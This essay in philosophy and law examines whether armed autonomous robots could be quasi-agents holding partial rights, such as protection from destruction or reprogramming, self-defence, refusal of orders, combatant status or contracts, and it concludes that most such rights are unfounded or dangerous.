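The philosopher Michael Robillard thinks there is no intermediate category of quasi-agent. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argued that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form. He was replying to Robert Sparrow, who holds that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause. Robillard restates his reply as a dilemma in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), a post for the US Naval Academy's centre for ethical leadership.

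Robillard thinks there are only two possibilities. If the weapon is an actual autonomous agent and decision-maker, it is responsible for its own targeting decisions, and its agency also gives it "rights or at least interests warranting our moral concern". If it is not such an agent, it has no responsibility, rights or interests, and the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible instead. He lists "quasi-agents" among the expressions that discourage designers and users from taking the care he would expect of a doctor or a lawyer.

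The dilemma links two conditions that the presupposition argument treats as separate: that a robot can be wronged and that it can be answerable. If Robillard is right, nobody can put even part of the blame on a robot without owing it something in return. In an earlier post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says that if these weapons are genuine agents, then switching them off, reprogramming them or having them fight our wars could be serious wrongs. An army that blamed its robot for a massacre would therefore have to explain what entitled it to send the robot there.

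Robillard believes that the weapons are not agents. He thinks that no program will ever be conscious, and that what looks like a machine's decision is its programmers' collective intention carried out in the physical world. A reader can reject that prediction about consciousness and still accept the dilemma, because it depends on two other claims, that agency brings rights or interests and that agency is all or nothing.

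### Whether agency brings moral standing

Robillard does little to defend the first claim. In the earlier post he describes an agent in the morally relevant sense as something that can guide itself by moral and epistemic reasons, can bear responsibility, and can bear rights or interests. Including the last item makes it trivially true that agents can have rights or interests. But a machine that could respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility, yet had no interests, would then count as a non-agent. Robillard would have to say that it bears no responsibility, although by description it could. For his two cases to cover everything in the way he needs, he must show that no such machine is possible.

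Kant's moral philosophy offers an argument that a being answerable for its actions also has moral standing. As Solum reports, Kant defined a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to it, and moral personality as the freedom of a rational being under moral laws. Neither definition mentions human biology, and Kant thought that humans would have moral duties to non-human persons. On this view, the capacity that makes someone answerable also entitles them to respect. The argument has some force, because if people demand that a being weigh their claims against its own aims, and accept its reasons as reasons, it is hard to see how they could then treat it as a mere thing.

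The Kantian argument applies only to a robot that sets its own ends, and Lin and colleagues do not want anyone to build one. They warn against "rampancy", in which an AI overwrites its basic goals, including the laws of war. They also object that a robot with Kantian autonomy would take moral responsibility away from the commanding officer. If the partial rights they forecast are moral rights, the forecast conflicts with their design advice, because they would expect a machine to gain those rights while engineers withheld the property on which Kant bases them.

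Some recent philosophers keep the link between autonomy and respect without relying on Kant's whole system. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) uses Warren Quinn's distinction between the *morality of humanity*, which concerns the welfare of others, and the *morality of respect*, which limits what people may do to rational agents. Such agents have authority over their own lives even when they use it badly. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation that the patient has refused may improve her welfare and still wrong her. Many animals plausibly fall under the morality of humanity alone. Mogensen argues that there could be beings that fall under the morality of respect alone, because they are autonomous although nothing can go well or badly for them. He does not claim that such beings could lack consciousness, since on some plausible views autonomy requires it.

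Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) go further in *Artificial Persons*, arguing that an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person and not merely a moral patient. They use John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which a person is whoever has two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience. They do not believe current systems have these powers, or that the powers will emerge by themselves in later models, so developers would probably have to design for them. The powers must also persist over time, which would probably exclude a robot whose operators wipe its memory after each mission.

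These arguments set a high standard, and a robot that met it would deserve far more than partial rights. Others propose a lower one. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggested that *robust agency*, roughly sophisticated planning and pursuit of goals, may be enough for moral standing even without experience. Delon, in *Agential value*, defends agency as an independent and sufficient source of welfare and moral status, an idea he credits mainly to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) adds desires and the potential to perfect one's own capacities to the possible grounds, and treats them all as hypotheses worth taking seriously. The lower standard matters most for weapons, because a robot that uses a large AI model to plan a long mission already pursues goals with some sophistication. If the standard is low enough, some military robots may be close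 to meeting it.

The obvious reply is that failing at a goal is not necessarily bad for whatever fails. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an entity can have welfare only if outcomes can be better or worse for it, and doubts that this makes sense if the entity experiences nothing when its goal is frustrated. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini have argued that AI agents could have wellbeing without consciousness, for instance if wellbeing consists in satisfying desires. Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that their defence of this claim fails.

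DeGrazia points out that a car needs oil to run properly but has no interest in getting any, because it has no experience of what happens to it. He also imagines a robot that takes a child to school and is annoyed with itself for being late twice in one week. If the robot really cares about arriving on time, success and failure will normally satisfy or frustrate it, so it is sentient and has interests. A loitering munition that runs out of fuel before it finds a radar has failed, and its owner has lost money, but there is no reason to think that anything bad has happened to the munition itself. The school robot has moral standing because it cares, and its planning contributes nothing to that standing. This seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that robust agency grounds moral standing unless the agency includes some form of caring.

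DeGrazia holds that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral status. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes the same assumption and distinguishes it from the view that any consciousness is enough. The two views differ over a "Vulcan", a being that is conscious but never feels good or bad. If moral status requires sentience, nobody can wrong a Vulcan by frustrating its plans.

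If this is correct, and Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, then a machine could be morally responsible for its acts even though nobody could wrong it, and Robillard's first claim would be false. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people normally take all moral agents to be moral patients as well. That is a reasonable generalisation from human beings, the only known full moral agents, but it is weak evidence about machines.

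Robillard's claim is therefore plausible but unproven for a full moral agent, and it fails for agency in the weaker senses. A landmine that runs unattended and a munition that chooses its own route are agents of a kind, but neither gains moral standing from that. Someone who calls a robot an "agent" in a draft law because it plans its own missions has not conceded that the robot has rights.

### Whether agency is all or nothing

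A weapon logically either is an agent or isn't, but this does not rule out quasi-agents. A sixteen-year-old is also either an adult or not, and nobody concludes that she must answer for everything she does or for nothing. To rule out quasi-agents, Robillard needs the stronger claim that anything short of full agency bears no responsibility at all.

He does not hold to it himself. In the earlier post he writes that if a weapon has autonomy of its own, moral responsibility falls on it "in direct proportion to the degree of the autonomy it possessed", which allows for small amounts of responsibility. He might reply that a machine has no responsibility below a threshold and varying amounts above it. That would be consistent, but a robot just above the threshold would then bear a little responsibility and humans would bear most of it, so "quasi-agent" would be a fair name for the robot.

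Like Asaro's continuum, other accounts treat agency as a matter of degree. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, holds that a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour across many environments to achieve coherent goals. Ward considers three conditions necessary for personhood: agency, theory of mind (the ability to ascribe beliefs and intentions to others), and self-awareness, which includes the ability to evaluate oneself and change as a result. In January 2025 Ward found the evidence about language models mixed, and knew of no test for the ability to evaluate oneself and change. On an account like this, a robot can have a good deal of agency without being a person.

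The most familiar reply to Robillard is that children are partial agents. If a four-year-old finds her father's pistol and shoots her brother, nobody blames her. If a fifteen-year-old does it in anger, he bears some blame, though perhaps less than an adult would. Responsibility increases with understanding and self-control, but children have full moral standing at every age, since hurting the four-year-old is no less wrong than hurting the fifteen-year-old. Their case therefore refutes the view that agency is all or nothing, but it doesn't support the idea that a partial agent has partial moral standing. Any standing that a robot had would need a basis other than agency, as a newborn's does.

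A second reply is that group agents, such as companies and states, can arguably answer for their acts without having feelings that others could hurt. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) uses the account of group agents given by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. On this account, an agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and acts to close the gap. It is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and has control over which it takes. A company can arguably meet these conditions through its board and procedures.

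Laukyte also concludes that artificial agents which meet the same conditions should have rights like those of group agents, since it would be inconsistent to recognise one kind of non-human agent but not the other. (List and Pettit seem to reject the parallel, as Laukyte acknowledges, but they have a very simple robot in mind.) The argument is persuasive against anyone who says that only humans can have legal rights. Whether it gives a reason to grant rights to robots depends on why companies have rights.

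Group agents are also a problem for the half of the dilemma that Robillard prefers. He thinks that a weapon that is not an agent is an institution in physical form, and that it makes no moral difference whether a set of procedures runs in software or in an office building full of workers. But the law has made institutions into legal persons more often than anything else. If the robot is like a company, it follows that it has no moral rights, but not that it cannot have legal ones.

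### Children, impaired adults and companies

Lin and colleagues look for precedents in how the law treats children, adults with impaired judgement and companies. None of these is a normal adult human being, but the differences among them matter more than that similarity.

| | Has moral standing | Can answer for its acts | Whose interests its legal status mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | No | The newborn's |
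| Fifteen-year-old | Yes | In part | The fifteen-year-old's |
| Adult drugged against her will | Yes | Normally, but not for this act | Her own |
| Company | Not on the usual view | Disputed | Those of its owners, staff and creditors |
| Armed robot in 2026 | Not established | Not established | It has no legal status of its own |

The 2008 study relies on a comparison between robots and children, but the law treats killing a child as murder because a child matters for its own sake. If the comparison held in this respect, destroying an armed robot would be something like murder, which nobody in the debate proposes. Without that protection, the comparison covers only incapacity. But a robot that is merely an object already cannot make contracts in its own name, so it does not need a new status to make it incapable of doing so.

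Childhood also ends, and the law withholds powers from children partly because they will grow into them. Lin and colleagues come close to this point elsewhere in the study, when they answer Sparrow. They consider a defence of military robots by analogy with parents who raise a child to be a soldier, and the objection that a child will develop free will and a robot will not. They do not defend the analogy, but fall back on describing the robot as a tool that cannot change its goals, which means that it must never mature as a child does.

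Chopra and White point out in *Artificial Agents* that in Anglo-American law, children who cannot make contracts for themselves can still make them on behalf of adults. This rule would be a better comparison for quasi-agent status because the child's power serves the adult, so the comparison assumes nothing about a robot's moral standing. The rule does require the child to understand the nature of the act, and Chopra and White think the law would have to relax this requirement for machines without human-like intelligence.

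The impaired adult is a poor precedent for a different reason. Diminished responsibility reduces a responsibility that the person would otherwise have had. A woman is normally answerable for her driving, but not if she crashes because a stranger drugged her. A robot is not normally answerable for anything, so it has no responsibility to reduce. People with lifelong impairments may never have been answerable either, but the law protects them for their own sake, as it does children.

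Solum argues that rights do not depend on the ability to carry the matching burdens, since infants and insane people have some constitutional rights without the usual legal liabilities. He adds in a footnote that the law may treat them this way only because they are human, in which case we can conclude nothing about machines from the example.

A robot without moral standing can have a legal status, as a company does, even though nobody can wrong either of them for its own sake. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) distinguishes the moral personhood that interests him from the "fictitious legal personhood" of corporations, and a drafter of quasi-agent status should do the same. Lin and colleagues discuss companies only at the end, where they ask how anyone could punish a robot, and they say that the analogy still needs a great deal of work.

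The resemblance gives only limited support to robot rights. Solum suggests that a company may be only a "placeholder" for the rights of natural persons. If the government seizes a company's warehouse, the shareholders lose money, so the company's right against seizure protects them. He concludes that companies' constitutional rights provide no positive support for giving AI systems such rights. An armed robot has no shareholders, and the state that owns it is already a legal person that can defend its property in its own name. Companies therefore show that legal rights can exist without moral standing, but anyone who wants to give a robot rights still has to name the people those rights would serve. This also answers Laukyte's charge of inconsistency, because the law can treat companies and robots differently without prejudice if only the companies' rights serve people who need them.

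### Solum's trustee and Solum's slave

The difference between the two thought experiments in Solum's essay is the clearest guide to what a legal status for robots has to assume. In the first, a program gradually takes over the work of a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. It starts by helping a human trustee invest the money, pay the beneficiaries and file the tax returns. Later it invests better than humans do, so people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice. One human can then administer thousands of trusts by signing what the program prepares. Finally, someone who wants to avoid paying the trustee's fee, or who worries about embezzlement, tries to appoint the program itself as trustee.

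Solum first asks whether the program would be competent. One objection is that it could not compensate for a loss or suffer a penalty. He replies that it might insure itself against claims for carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human could, though he finds punishment for deliberate wrongdoing a harder problem. Another objection is that it would lack judgement. Suppose the trust requires investment in bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and a revolution then makes them worthless. A court would tell a human trustee to stop buying, but a program that failed to see the significance of the revolution might continue because the price was low. A trustee must also be fair to beneficiaries whose interests conflict and know when to settle a lawsuit. Solum finds no category of limited trustee in existing law, so a program would have to handle all of these tasks to qualify. He can imagine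 a new, more limited role for it, provided that somebody could take over when unforeseen problems arose.

In the first thought experiment, Solum never needs to know whether the program would mind losing the job. In the second, an AI goes to court and claims that nobody may own it, because the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids slavery. Solum sets aside what he calls the easy justifications for giving an AI constitutional rights, such as that its freedom of speech would provide humans with useful information, and asks whether the law should protect the AI for its own sake. Consciousness, feelings and interests then become relevant. He takes the central question about consciousness to be whether the AI could experience its life as a good to itself.

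He expects judges and juries to rely on their everyday experience of such machines. If those machines behaved as only conscious beings do, judges and juries would tend to believe they were conscious. That was a sensible prediction in 1992, but it is now poor guidance for a court. Schwitzgebel describes a robot built from a language model that patrols a shopping mall and, when a man attacks it with a crowbar, falls to its knees and begs a customer for protection. He argues that some customers would believe the robot was suffering, even though experts could agree that it was no more conscious than a desktop computer.

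Lin and colleagues cite the trustee case but merge Solum's two thought experiments. They report Solum as arguing that a court would ultimately decide whether an AI could stand trial as a legal agent by asking whether it has moral agency and whether it could be punished. But Solum begins his discussion of the trustee by asking whether the program can do the work, and he treats punishment as one objection among several. A reader who knows the case only from the 2008 study could easily conclude that every legal role requires a moral agent.

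An armed robot's competence is independent of its moral standing. A sentry robot that always distinguished a farmer with a spade from a soldier with a rifle would be competent at a guard's work, but that would be no evidence that switching it off wrongs it. A robot that could suffer would have a moral claim against needless suffering even if it shot badly.

Weapons also have a weak case for the second kind of claim where it rests on autonomy. Solum considers an AI with a "controller", a device whose red "Obey" button makes the AI unable to refuse a command. He argues that the mere possibility of such a device is no reason to deny legal personhood to AI systems without one, just as a brain implant that controlled one man's actions would not show that all humans lack free will. But a person with the implant would have lost an important capacity, and the robots that Lin and colleagues recommend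 would be built with the equivalent of that implant.

### Which readings carry the presupposition

The moral reading carries the presupposition for both rights and duties. The protective reading carries it for rights, because there is no reason to protect a thing for its own sake if it has none. The instrumental reading does not presuppose moral standing at all. It has to meet other conditions, that the robot can fill the role and that the people it is supposed to serve are better off, and evidence about consciousness has no bearing on either. (Whether the usual theories of what a right is would let such a robot hold one is a separate problem.)

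A single statute can mix the readings, so an assessor should test each clause by asking who loses if somebody breaks it. If a clause forbids soldiers to damage a robot without good reason, the state loses its property when they break it, so the clause is instrumental. A rule that nobody may alter a robot's software after an incident without a judge's permission is also instrumental if its purpose is to preserve evidence, because the victims and the investigators lose when somebody breaks it. The rule presupposes moral standing only if its purpose is to spare the robot a loss of its own. Since the same words can serve either purpose, the legislature should state which one it intends.

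Someone might defend a protective clause on the ground that the robot *may* have moral standing. This defense can draw on Schwitzgebel's idea of debatable personhood, which an AI system has if it is reasonable to think that it might be a person and also reasonable to think that it might fall far short of one. Treating such a system as a person risks sacrificing real human interests for nothing, while not doing so risks a grievous wrong. A protective status adopted as a precaution would presuppose only a serious chance of moral standing, which is easier to show than standing itself.

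Even so, it has to be shown for the robot in question, and if the robot is armed, people may die because of a mistake in its favour. Schwitzgebel notes that soldiers already bury battlefield robots, "promote" them and sometimes risk their lives for them. If the law recognised the machine as having claims of its own, soldiers would have another reason to take such risks. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) recommends that developers avoid building systems whose moral standing is unclear, partly because the ambiguity could mislead users. That advice applies especially to armed robots, because an army that follows it does not need a precautionary status for them.

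## Which rights a robot without moral standing could hold

A legislature can declare that a robot has a right, as the law has done for temples and idols. The robot may then really hold that right, or the statute may only be an odd way of describing somebody else's right, depending on what a right is. The two main theories of rights give different reasons to doubt that a present-day weapon could hold one.

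### What makes someone a right-holder

Hohfeld paired every claim with a duty, but his scheme leaves open who holds the claim. In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, Kramer gives the example of an imaginary country where a well-paid man has two legal duties concerning his parents. He must pay each of them at least $5,000 a year, and he must report them to a surveillance agency if they criticise the government. The parents have a claim to the money but no claim to be reported, although both duties concern them equally directly.

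Interest theorists explain the difference by what the duty protects. In *Nature of Rights*, Raz holds that someone has a right if they can have rights and an aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. For Kramer, a being has a right if it belongs to the class that can hold claims and the duty by its nature protects something typically good for a being of that kind, whether or not that interest justifies the duty.

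Without that proviso, a law against defacing Old Master paintings would give the paintings claims, since they are in better condition if nobody slashes them. Kramer therefore distinguishes beings for whom the law imposes a duty from things that the duty merely concerns. He counts human beings and most animals as possible claim-holders, but not paintings, buildings or trees, however strictly the law protects them. He leaves open whether a future AI system that could reflect on itself and adapt accordingly might also hold claims, even without consciousness like ours.

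The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had drawn a similar line in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). Under his interest principle, only beings that have or can have interests can have rights. He argued that a right-holder must be able to benefit in its own person and to be represented by others, and that nobody can represent the interests of a thing that has none. A lawyer representing a loitering munition could find out what its owner wanted and what its manufacturer intended, but the munition would have no interests of its own to represent.

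Raz counts an individual as capable of having rights if its well-being has ultimate value or if it is an "artificial person" such as a corporation. A drafter could meet this condition by calling the robot an artificial person, but the label does not give the robot any well-being to justify a duty. With a corporation, the interests of the people behind it justify the duty.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* describes how a machine could hold claims through its role. Suppose somebody sets up a foundation to preserve an old manuscript, and an AI system runs it. The system has no personal stake in the manuscript, but as administrator it has an interest in nobody obstructing the work. That interest derives from a project that human beings thought worth pursuing. If the foundation replaces the system every five years, the old system loses its claims along with its post. On this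 account, an armed robot could hold claims if it administered some human project of its own. An ordinary weapon doesn't administer one, because the state pursues the war in its own name.

Proponents of the will theory identify claim-holders by their control over a duty instead of by whether they benefit from it. For H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, a claim-holder is a "small-scale sovereign" over someone else's duty. The holder can release the other party in advance, decide whether to act on a breach, and decide whether to insist on the remedy a court orders. Babies, animals and people in a coma can do none of this, so on Hart's theory they hold no claims.

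Under this theory, a machine could qualify for rights more easily than a baby. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* suggests that an AI system running a company would have a right in Hart's sense if it could decide whether to sue over an unpaid debt or forgive it, assuming that machines can hold such rights at all. Unlike a landmine, a robot that plans with a large AI model might make choices that count as control, although its developers supplied the standards by which it chooses. But the robot would also need legal authority to enforce or waive someone's duty, and an army has little reason to give a weapon that authority.

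The will theory also does not help a drafter who wants to give robots the rights of human soldiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* notes that the theory excludes rights the holder is unable to waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. Article 7 of the Third Geneva Convention bars prisoners of war from renouncing any of their rights under the convention, so on Hart's theory these would not be the prisoners' rights.

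The interest theory explains such protections better, but it has trouble with rights that people hold because of their job. A judge's own interests cannot justify the power to send someone to prison for life. Raz says that a journalist's right to protect sources rests on the public's interest in independent media. A robot's rights could serve other people in the same way, but the journalist also has a personal interest in protecting sources, which a robot would lack. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that even this personal interest is not sufficient to justify the corresponding duty if the public's interest is the real reason for it.

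A robot might still occupy one of Hohfeld's positions without having a right. Kramer counts a privilege, power or immunity as a right only if having it is typically good for the holder. A man who commits an assault changes his own legal position, because the police may now arrest him, but nobody would call that ability a right. By the same test, a robot's ability to change its owner's legal position would not be a right if the robot gains nothing from it.

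### Protection against destruction and reprogramming

A right not to be destroyed would be a claim against anyone who might damage the robot. In war, it could not bind enemy soldiers, who have a privilege to destroy military equipment. The state, as owner, already has a claim against everyone else. Giving the robot this right would add nothing to that protection and might prevent the state from scrapping its own machine.

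A right not to be reprogrammed would normally be a claim rather than an immunity, because an immunity protects against changes in one's legal position, and a technician who installs new software changes the machine. Such a claim would be dangerous. If engineers find that a sentry robot mistakes crutches for rifles, its army must be able to correct the fault or disable the robot at once. A duty to the robot to leave its software alone would keep the fault in place and endanger people on crutches. Rules that keep out hackers or preserve evidence do not depend on such a duty.

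Some people argue for protecting robots because of the effect on human character. Schröder, in *Robots and Rights*, suggests that avoiding disrespectful treatment of robots can help preserve a basic ethical continuity in human behaviour. If this is correct, it supports a rule against abusing lifelike machines for fun, which would benefit the people whom the abuser might otherwise mistreat later. It gives little support for protecting weapons, which armies build expecting that someone will try to destroy them.

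Even a robot that could suffer might have no right to continue existing. DeGrazia finds promise in the view that the full protection of rights belongs only to beings that see their own lives as a kind of story, and so have special long-term interests. On that view, a robot that felt pain but didn't see its life this way would still have moral status, and its owner would need a good reason to hurt it. But it would lack the stronger protection that stops others from sacrificing a person's life for the general good.

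### Self-defence

Self-defence is a privilege to use force that would otherwise be a crime, and it can extend to killing because the defender's life is at stake. The law is much stricter when only property is in danger. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it hit an intruder in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against them, reasoning that owners may not do with a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person.

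An armed robot that shoots a civilian to save itself is more like that shotgun than like a threatened person. Lin and colleagues defended such force largely by the cost of the machine, but the machine is still property, however much it costs. If an attack on the robot endangers people, perhaps because it carries explosives through a crowded street, force may be lawful because of the danger to them, and the privilege belongs to whoever uses the robot to protect them. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets whether or not they threaten the robot, so it does not need a right of self-defence against them either.

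Such a right would also remove one of the best arguments for using robots. Arkin, who designed the ethics module for armed robots, has argued that a machine can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target because it does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop. A robot can wait to see whether the driver is merely confused, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

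### Refusing unlawful orders

A soldier's right to refuse an unlawful order combines several of Hohfeld's positions. A commander has no power to create a duty to shoot prisoners, so the soldier has an immunity. The soldier also has a privilege to refuse, because refusing breaches no duty, and a claim that the army not punish the refusal. These positions matter because armies normally require soldiers to obey and punish those who do not.

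A robot has no legal duty to obey and cannot be court-martialled for failing to act. Its "right to refuse" can therefore mean only that it does not carry out an order. When the robot in the 2008 study refuses to attack a house full of children, the children benefit, and so does the commander, who might otherwise commit a war crime. These benefits depend on developers building in the refusal and commanders leaving it switched on.

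Treating refusal as the robot's right could get soldiers killed. A robot might misread its sensors and refuse a lawful order to cover retreating soldiers. If it had an immunity against such orders, the commander would have no authority to overrule it. A better rule would specify who may override a refusal, what they must check first, and how they must record their reasons.

### Property and contracts

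The power to make contracts is the easiest right to defend, because it requires the least of its holder. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* argues that a machine need not consciously understand a contract, as long as the other party can rely on the machine to adjust its later behaviour to the agreement. A supply robot that ordered fuel from a local dealer could meet this condition.

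If a robot bought fuel from a dealer for the state, the state would owe the dealer the money and would receive the fuel. The robot would have a power much as a purchasing clerk does, except that the clerk has a salary and a career to gain from the work. By Kramer's test, the robot's power would not be a right, because it would not benefit the robot.

Ownership is a larger bundle of claims against interference, privileges of use, and powers to sell or give away. A robot that owned its fuel would be no better off than one that burned the army's fuel. Its ownership would make a practical difference only if lawmakers wanted separate assets from which to pay victims, which is a choice of legal form. The robot's owner could also keep the power to cancel the arrangement, as a Roman master could take back the fund he let a slave manage.

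### Weapon or combatant

A soldier's privilege to kill depends on belonging to an armed force. Article 43 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a party's armed forces as all its organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party, and requires them to have an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. Their members, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants and "have the right to participate directly in hostilities".

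In practice, this privilege protects soldiers once they are captured. The enemy may detain them but may not try them for murder over lawful killings in battle, whereas a civilian who shoots a soldier has no such protection.

Article 43 does not expressly limit membership to human beings, but the rules that go with it make little sense when applied to anything else. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and Legality of Autonomous and Remote Weapons Systems*, examined whether the category of weapon still fits machines that make their own targeting decisions. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, compared such machines with weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and found every comparison inadequate. She argued that the weapon comparison understates the machine's capacity for independent action while the others overstate it, and concluded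 that states need new law.

Crootof is right that none of the comparisons fits in every respect, but a legal category does not need a perfect fit if its consequences are acceptable. Classifying the robot as a weapon has far better consequences, because it leaves the existing duties of states and attackers in place. Reclassifying it as a combatant would not make it easier to attack, since enemy forces may already destroy it as a military object. The change would mainly give the robot protections that endanger and burden the soldiers facing it. They would have to accept its surrender, and might die if the signal came from a software fault or a trick. They would also have to collect and care for it when it was damaged.

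Prisoner-of-war status would also entitle a robot to humane treatment, food and medical care, and to release when active hostilities end. Prisoners have to give their captor only their name, rank, date of birth and service number. This rule could stop a captor from reading a robot's memory, which would help the state that lost it. Releasing the robot would mean returning a working weapon. Under current law, captured military equipment becomes the captor's property, and under the Third Geneva Convention prisoners may keep neither arms nor horses. Horses can suffer, so moral standing alone has never been enough for prisoner-of-war status.

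### Whether a machine can receive the privilege to kill

A drafter might leave out the protections and give the robot only the privilege to kill. This would have almost no legal effect, because a robot, like a landmine, has no duty not to kill. Nobody can try it for murder, so it does not need protection from a trial. The people who deploy it do need the privilege, and giving the robot a separate one could make their legal position less clear. For example, a civilian contractor who launched the robot might argue that a lawful combatant had done the killing.

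Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers have a moral complaint when a robot kills them in circumstances where a human enemy could have done so without wronging them. They begin with the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to fight, whichever side has the just cause. They explain this doctrine by a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because such institutions protect other people's rights. This duty is why a foreign police officer does not wrong a tourist by giving her reasonable orders.

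In war, they argue, the duty requires soldiers to give up their claim not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who represent a basically just state and obey military norms. Those enemy soldiers gain a privilege to attack them and give up the same claim in return. Soldiers keep this claim against ordinary civilians, so a civilian who kills a soldier normally still wrongs him.

Skerker and colleagues hold that only someone who can have duties can receive such a privilege, since having permission to do something includes being able to judge whether to do it. That judgement takes moral maturity, particularly a grasp of the value of human life. People acquire this grasp by caring about their own projects and knowing that they will die, and then recognising that other lives matter as much to those who live them. A machine "cannot fear death nor savor life", so soldiers cannot cede their claim to it.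 The officer who deploys it cannot pass on the privilege either, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her financial papers may not send them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues answer the objection that missiles do not value life either by arguing that a gun or missile does not target anybody. The officer who launches a missile from a submarine makes the targeting decision, and can grasp its seriousness however far away the victims are. An autonomous weapon makes that decision in the officer's place. They accept that a crude weapon is only a means by which people kill, so their argument concerns machines sophisticated enough to do the targeting but unable to have duties.

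A machine might be able to follow the laws of war without understanding why lives matter. Skerker and colleagues make a good case for this by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier can take a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or weigh civilian deaths wrongly against military gain. A machine might break the rules less often than humans simply because it identifies objects more accurately and reacts faster, without being any better at moral judgement.

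The argument does not settle where missiles end and robots begin. A radar-hunting munition selects which radar to hit and kills the crew beside it. If the officer who launched it targeted that crew, it is hard to see why an officer who sends a robot into a defined area does not target the soldiers it finds there. If the officer did not target the crew, then by this argument armies have been wronging radar crews for decades. The argument also has the awkward implication that a soldier killed by a robot that spares children suffers this particular wrong, while a soldier killed by a landmine, which cannot tell him from a child, does not.

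Skerker and colleagues base their account on volunteers, who accept the risks of the role when they enlist, and say that conscripts need a more complex argument, which the paper does not give. If enlisting is what cedes the claim, conscripts have not ceded it to anyone, and a human enemy wrongs them as much as a robot does. If the duty to support just institutions is enough by itself, it covers conscripts too, but then it is less clear why soldiers should owe cooperation to a foreign army only while humans choose its targets. A driver who stops at a red light defers to the authority that installed it without seeming to cede any claim to the light.

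Skerker and colleagues would reply that people cede rights only to moral equals. They say that an army of children, or of sociopaths who enjoy killing, would wrong the soldiers it attacked because its members are not fit to have duties. Their view may be morally correct, but the law does not require moral equality, since a sociopath in uniform is a combatant under Article 43. Their argument therefore gives a moral reason against deploying these robots, though they do not claim it is decisive in every case. It does not show that a legislature could not grant the privilege.

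Lin and colleagues expect a robot with a status between tool and person to have partial rights. Skerker and colleagues see that intermediate status as a problem, because the machine takes the targeting decision away from a human without doing enough to be entitled to make it. Their objection makes it harder to use quasi-agency to justify a privilege to kill.

### Freedom of action and reciprocity

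Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, also make a right depend on a capacity that machines lack by themselves, but they think a user can supply it. They argue that nobody can have the right to act without interference unless they can recognise it in others and are open to blame or punishment for violating it. They draw on the theory that wrongdoers forfeit some of their rights, which is one way to justify imprisonment. On their account, small children and people with severe mental disorders do not have the full right to act freely, because they cannot meet its conditions.

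Autonomous machines cannot meet them either. So when a machine acts freely, it relies on a right that its user has transferred to it for the user's own purposes, and the user's duty to respect other people transfers with that right. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke apply this to self-driving cars and to weapons, where the user may be a military leader or a state.

This is a persuasive argument against giving robots their own right to act freely. If a patrol robot cannot recognise a farmer's right to cross a field, it has no claim that the farmer keep out of its way. But the argument covers only freedom of action, since infants have other rights without being able to bear the matching burdens. According to teaching notes on Raz's theory from Pomona College, his argument does not depend on whether having duties is a condition of having rights. The lack of any established interest rules out protective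 claims for a present-day robot, and the robot's inability to reciprocate is not a further reason to deny them.

The idea of lending a right also fits war imperfectly. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke compare the user to a manager who hires a data analyst and gives her access to sensitive files. Other members of the board must then not interfere with her work. An enemy soldier has no comparable duty to leave a robot alone. The commander has only a privilege to attack, and can exercise it through the robot, as through a rifle, without transferring anything. The comparison with a loan still helps to show that users cannot lend a robot a privilege they do not have. If a civilian has no privilege to kill enemy soldiers, using a robot does not create one.

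### State vessels and military dogs

International law already gives some uncrewed machines a protection that can look like a right of their own. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel seized an underwater drone that the US Navy was using in the South China Sea. The United States called the drone a sovereign immune vessel and demanded its return, and China gave it back within a week. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, warships on the high seas are immune from the jurisdiction of every state except their own, and so are ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service.

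An uncrewed craft may not count as a warship, because the convention's definition requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. States can also disagree about whether a small drone is a ship. Neither question depends on whether the drone can think or feel. The immunity belongs to the state, which alone can waive it and which complains when another state ignores it. Hart could accept this because the state controls the immunity, and Raz could accept it because the immunity protects the state's interests. An armed uncrewed boat could therefore benefit from the immunity without becoming a quasi-agent.

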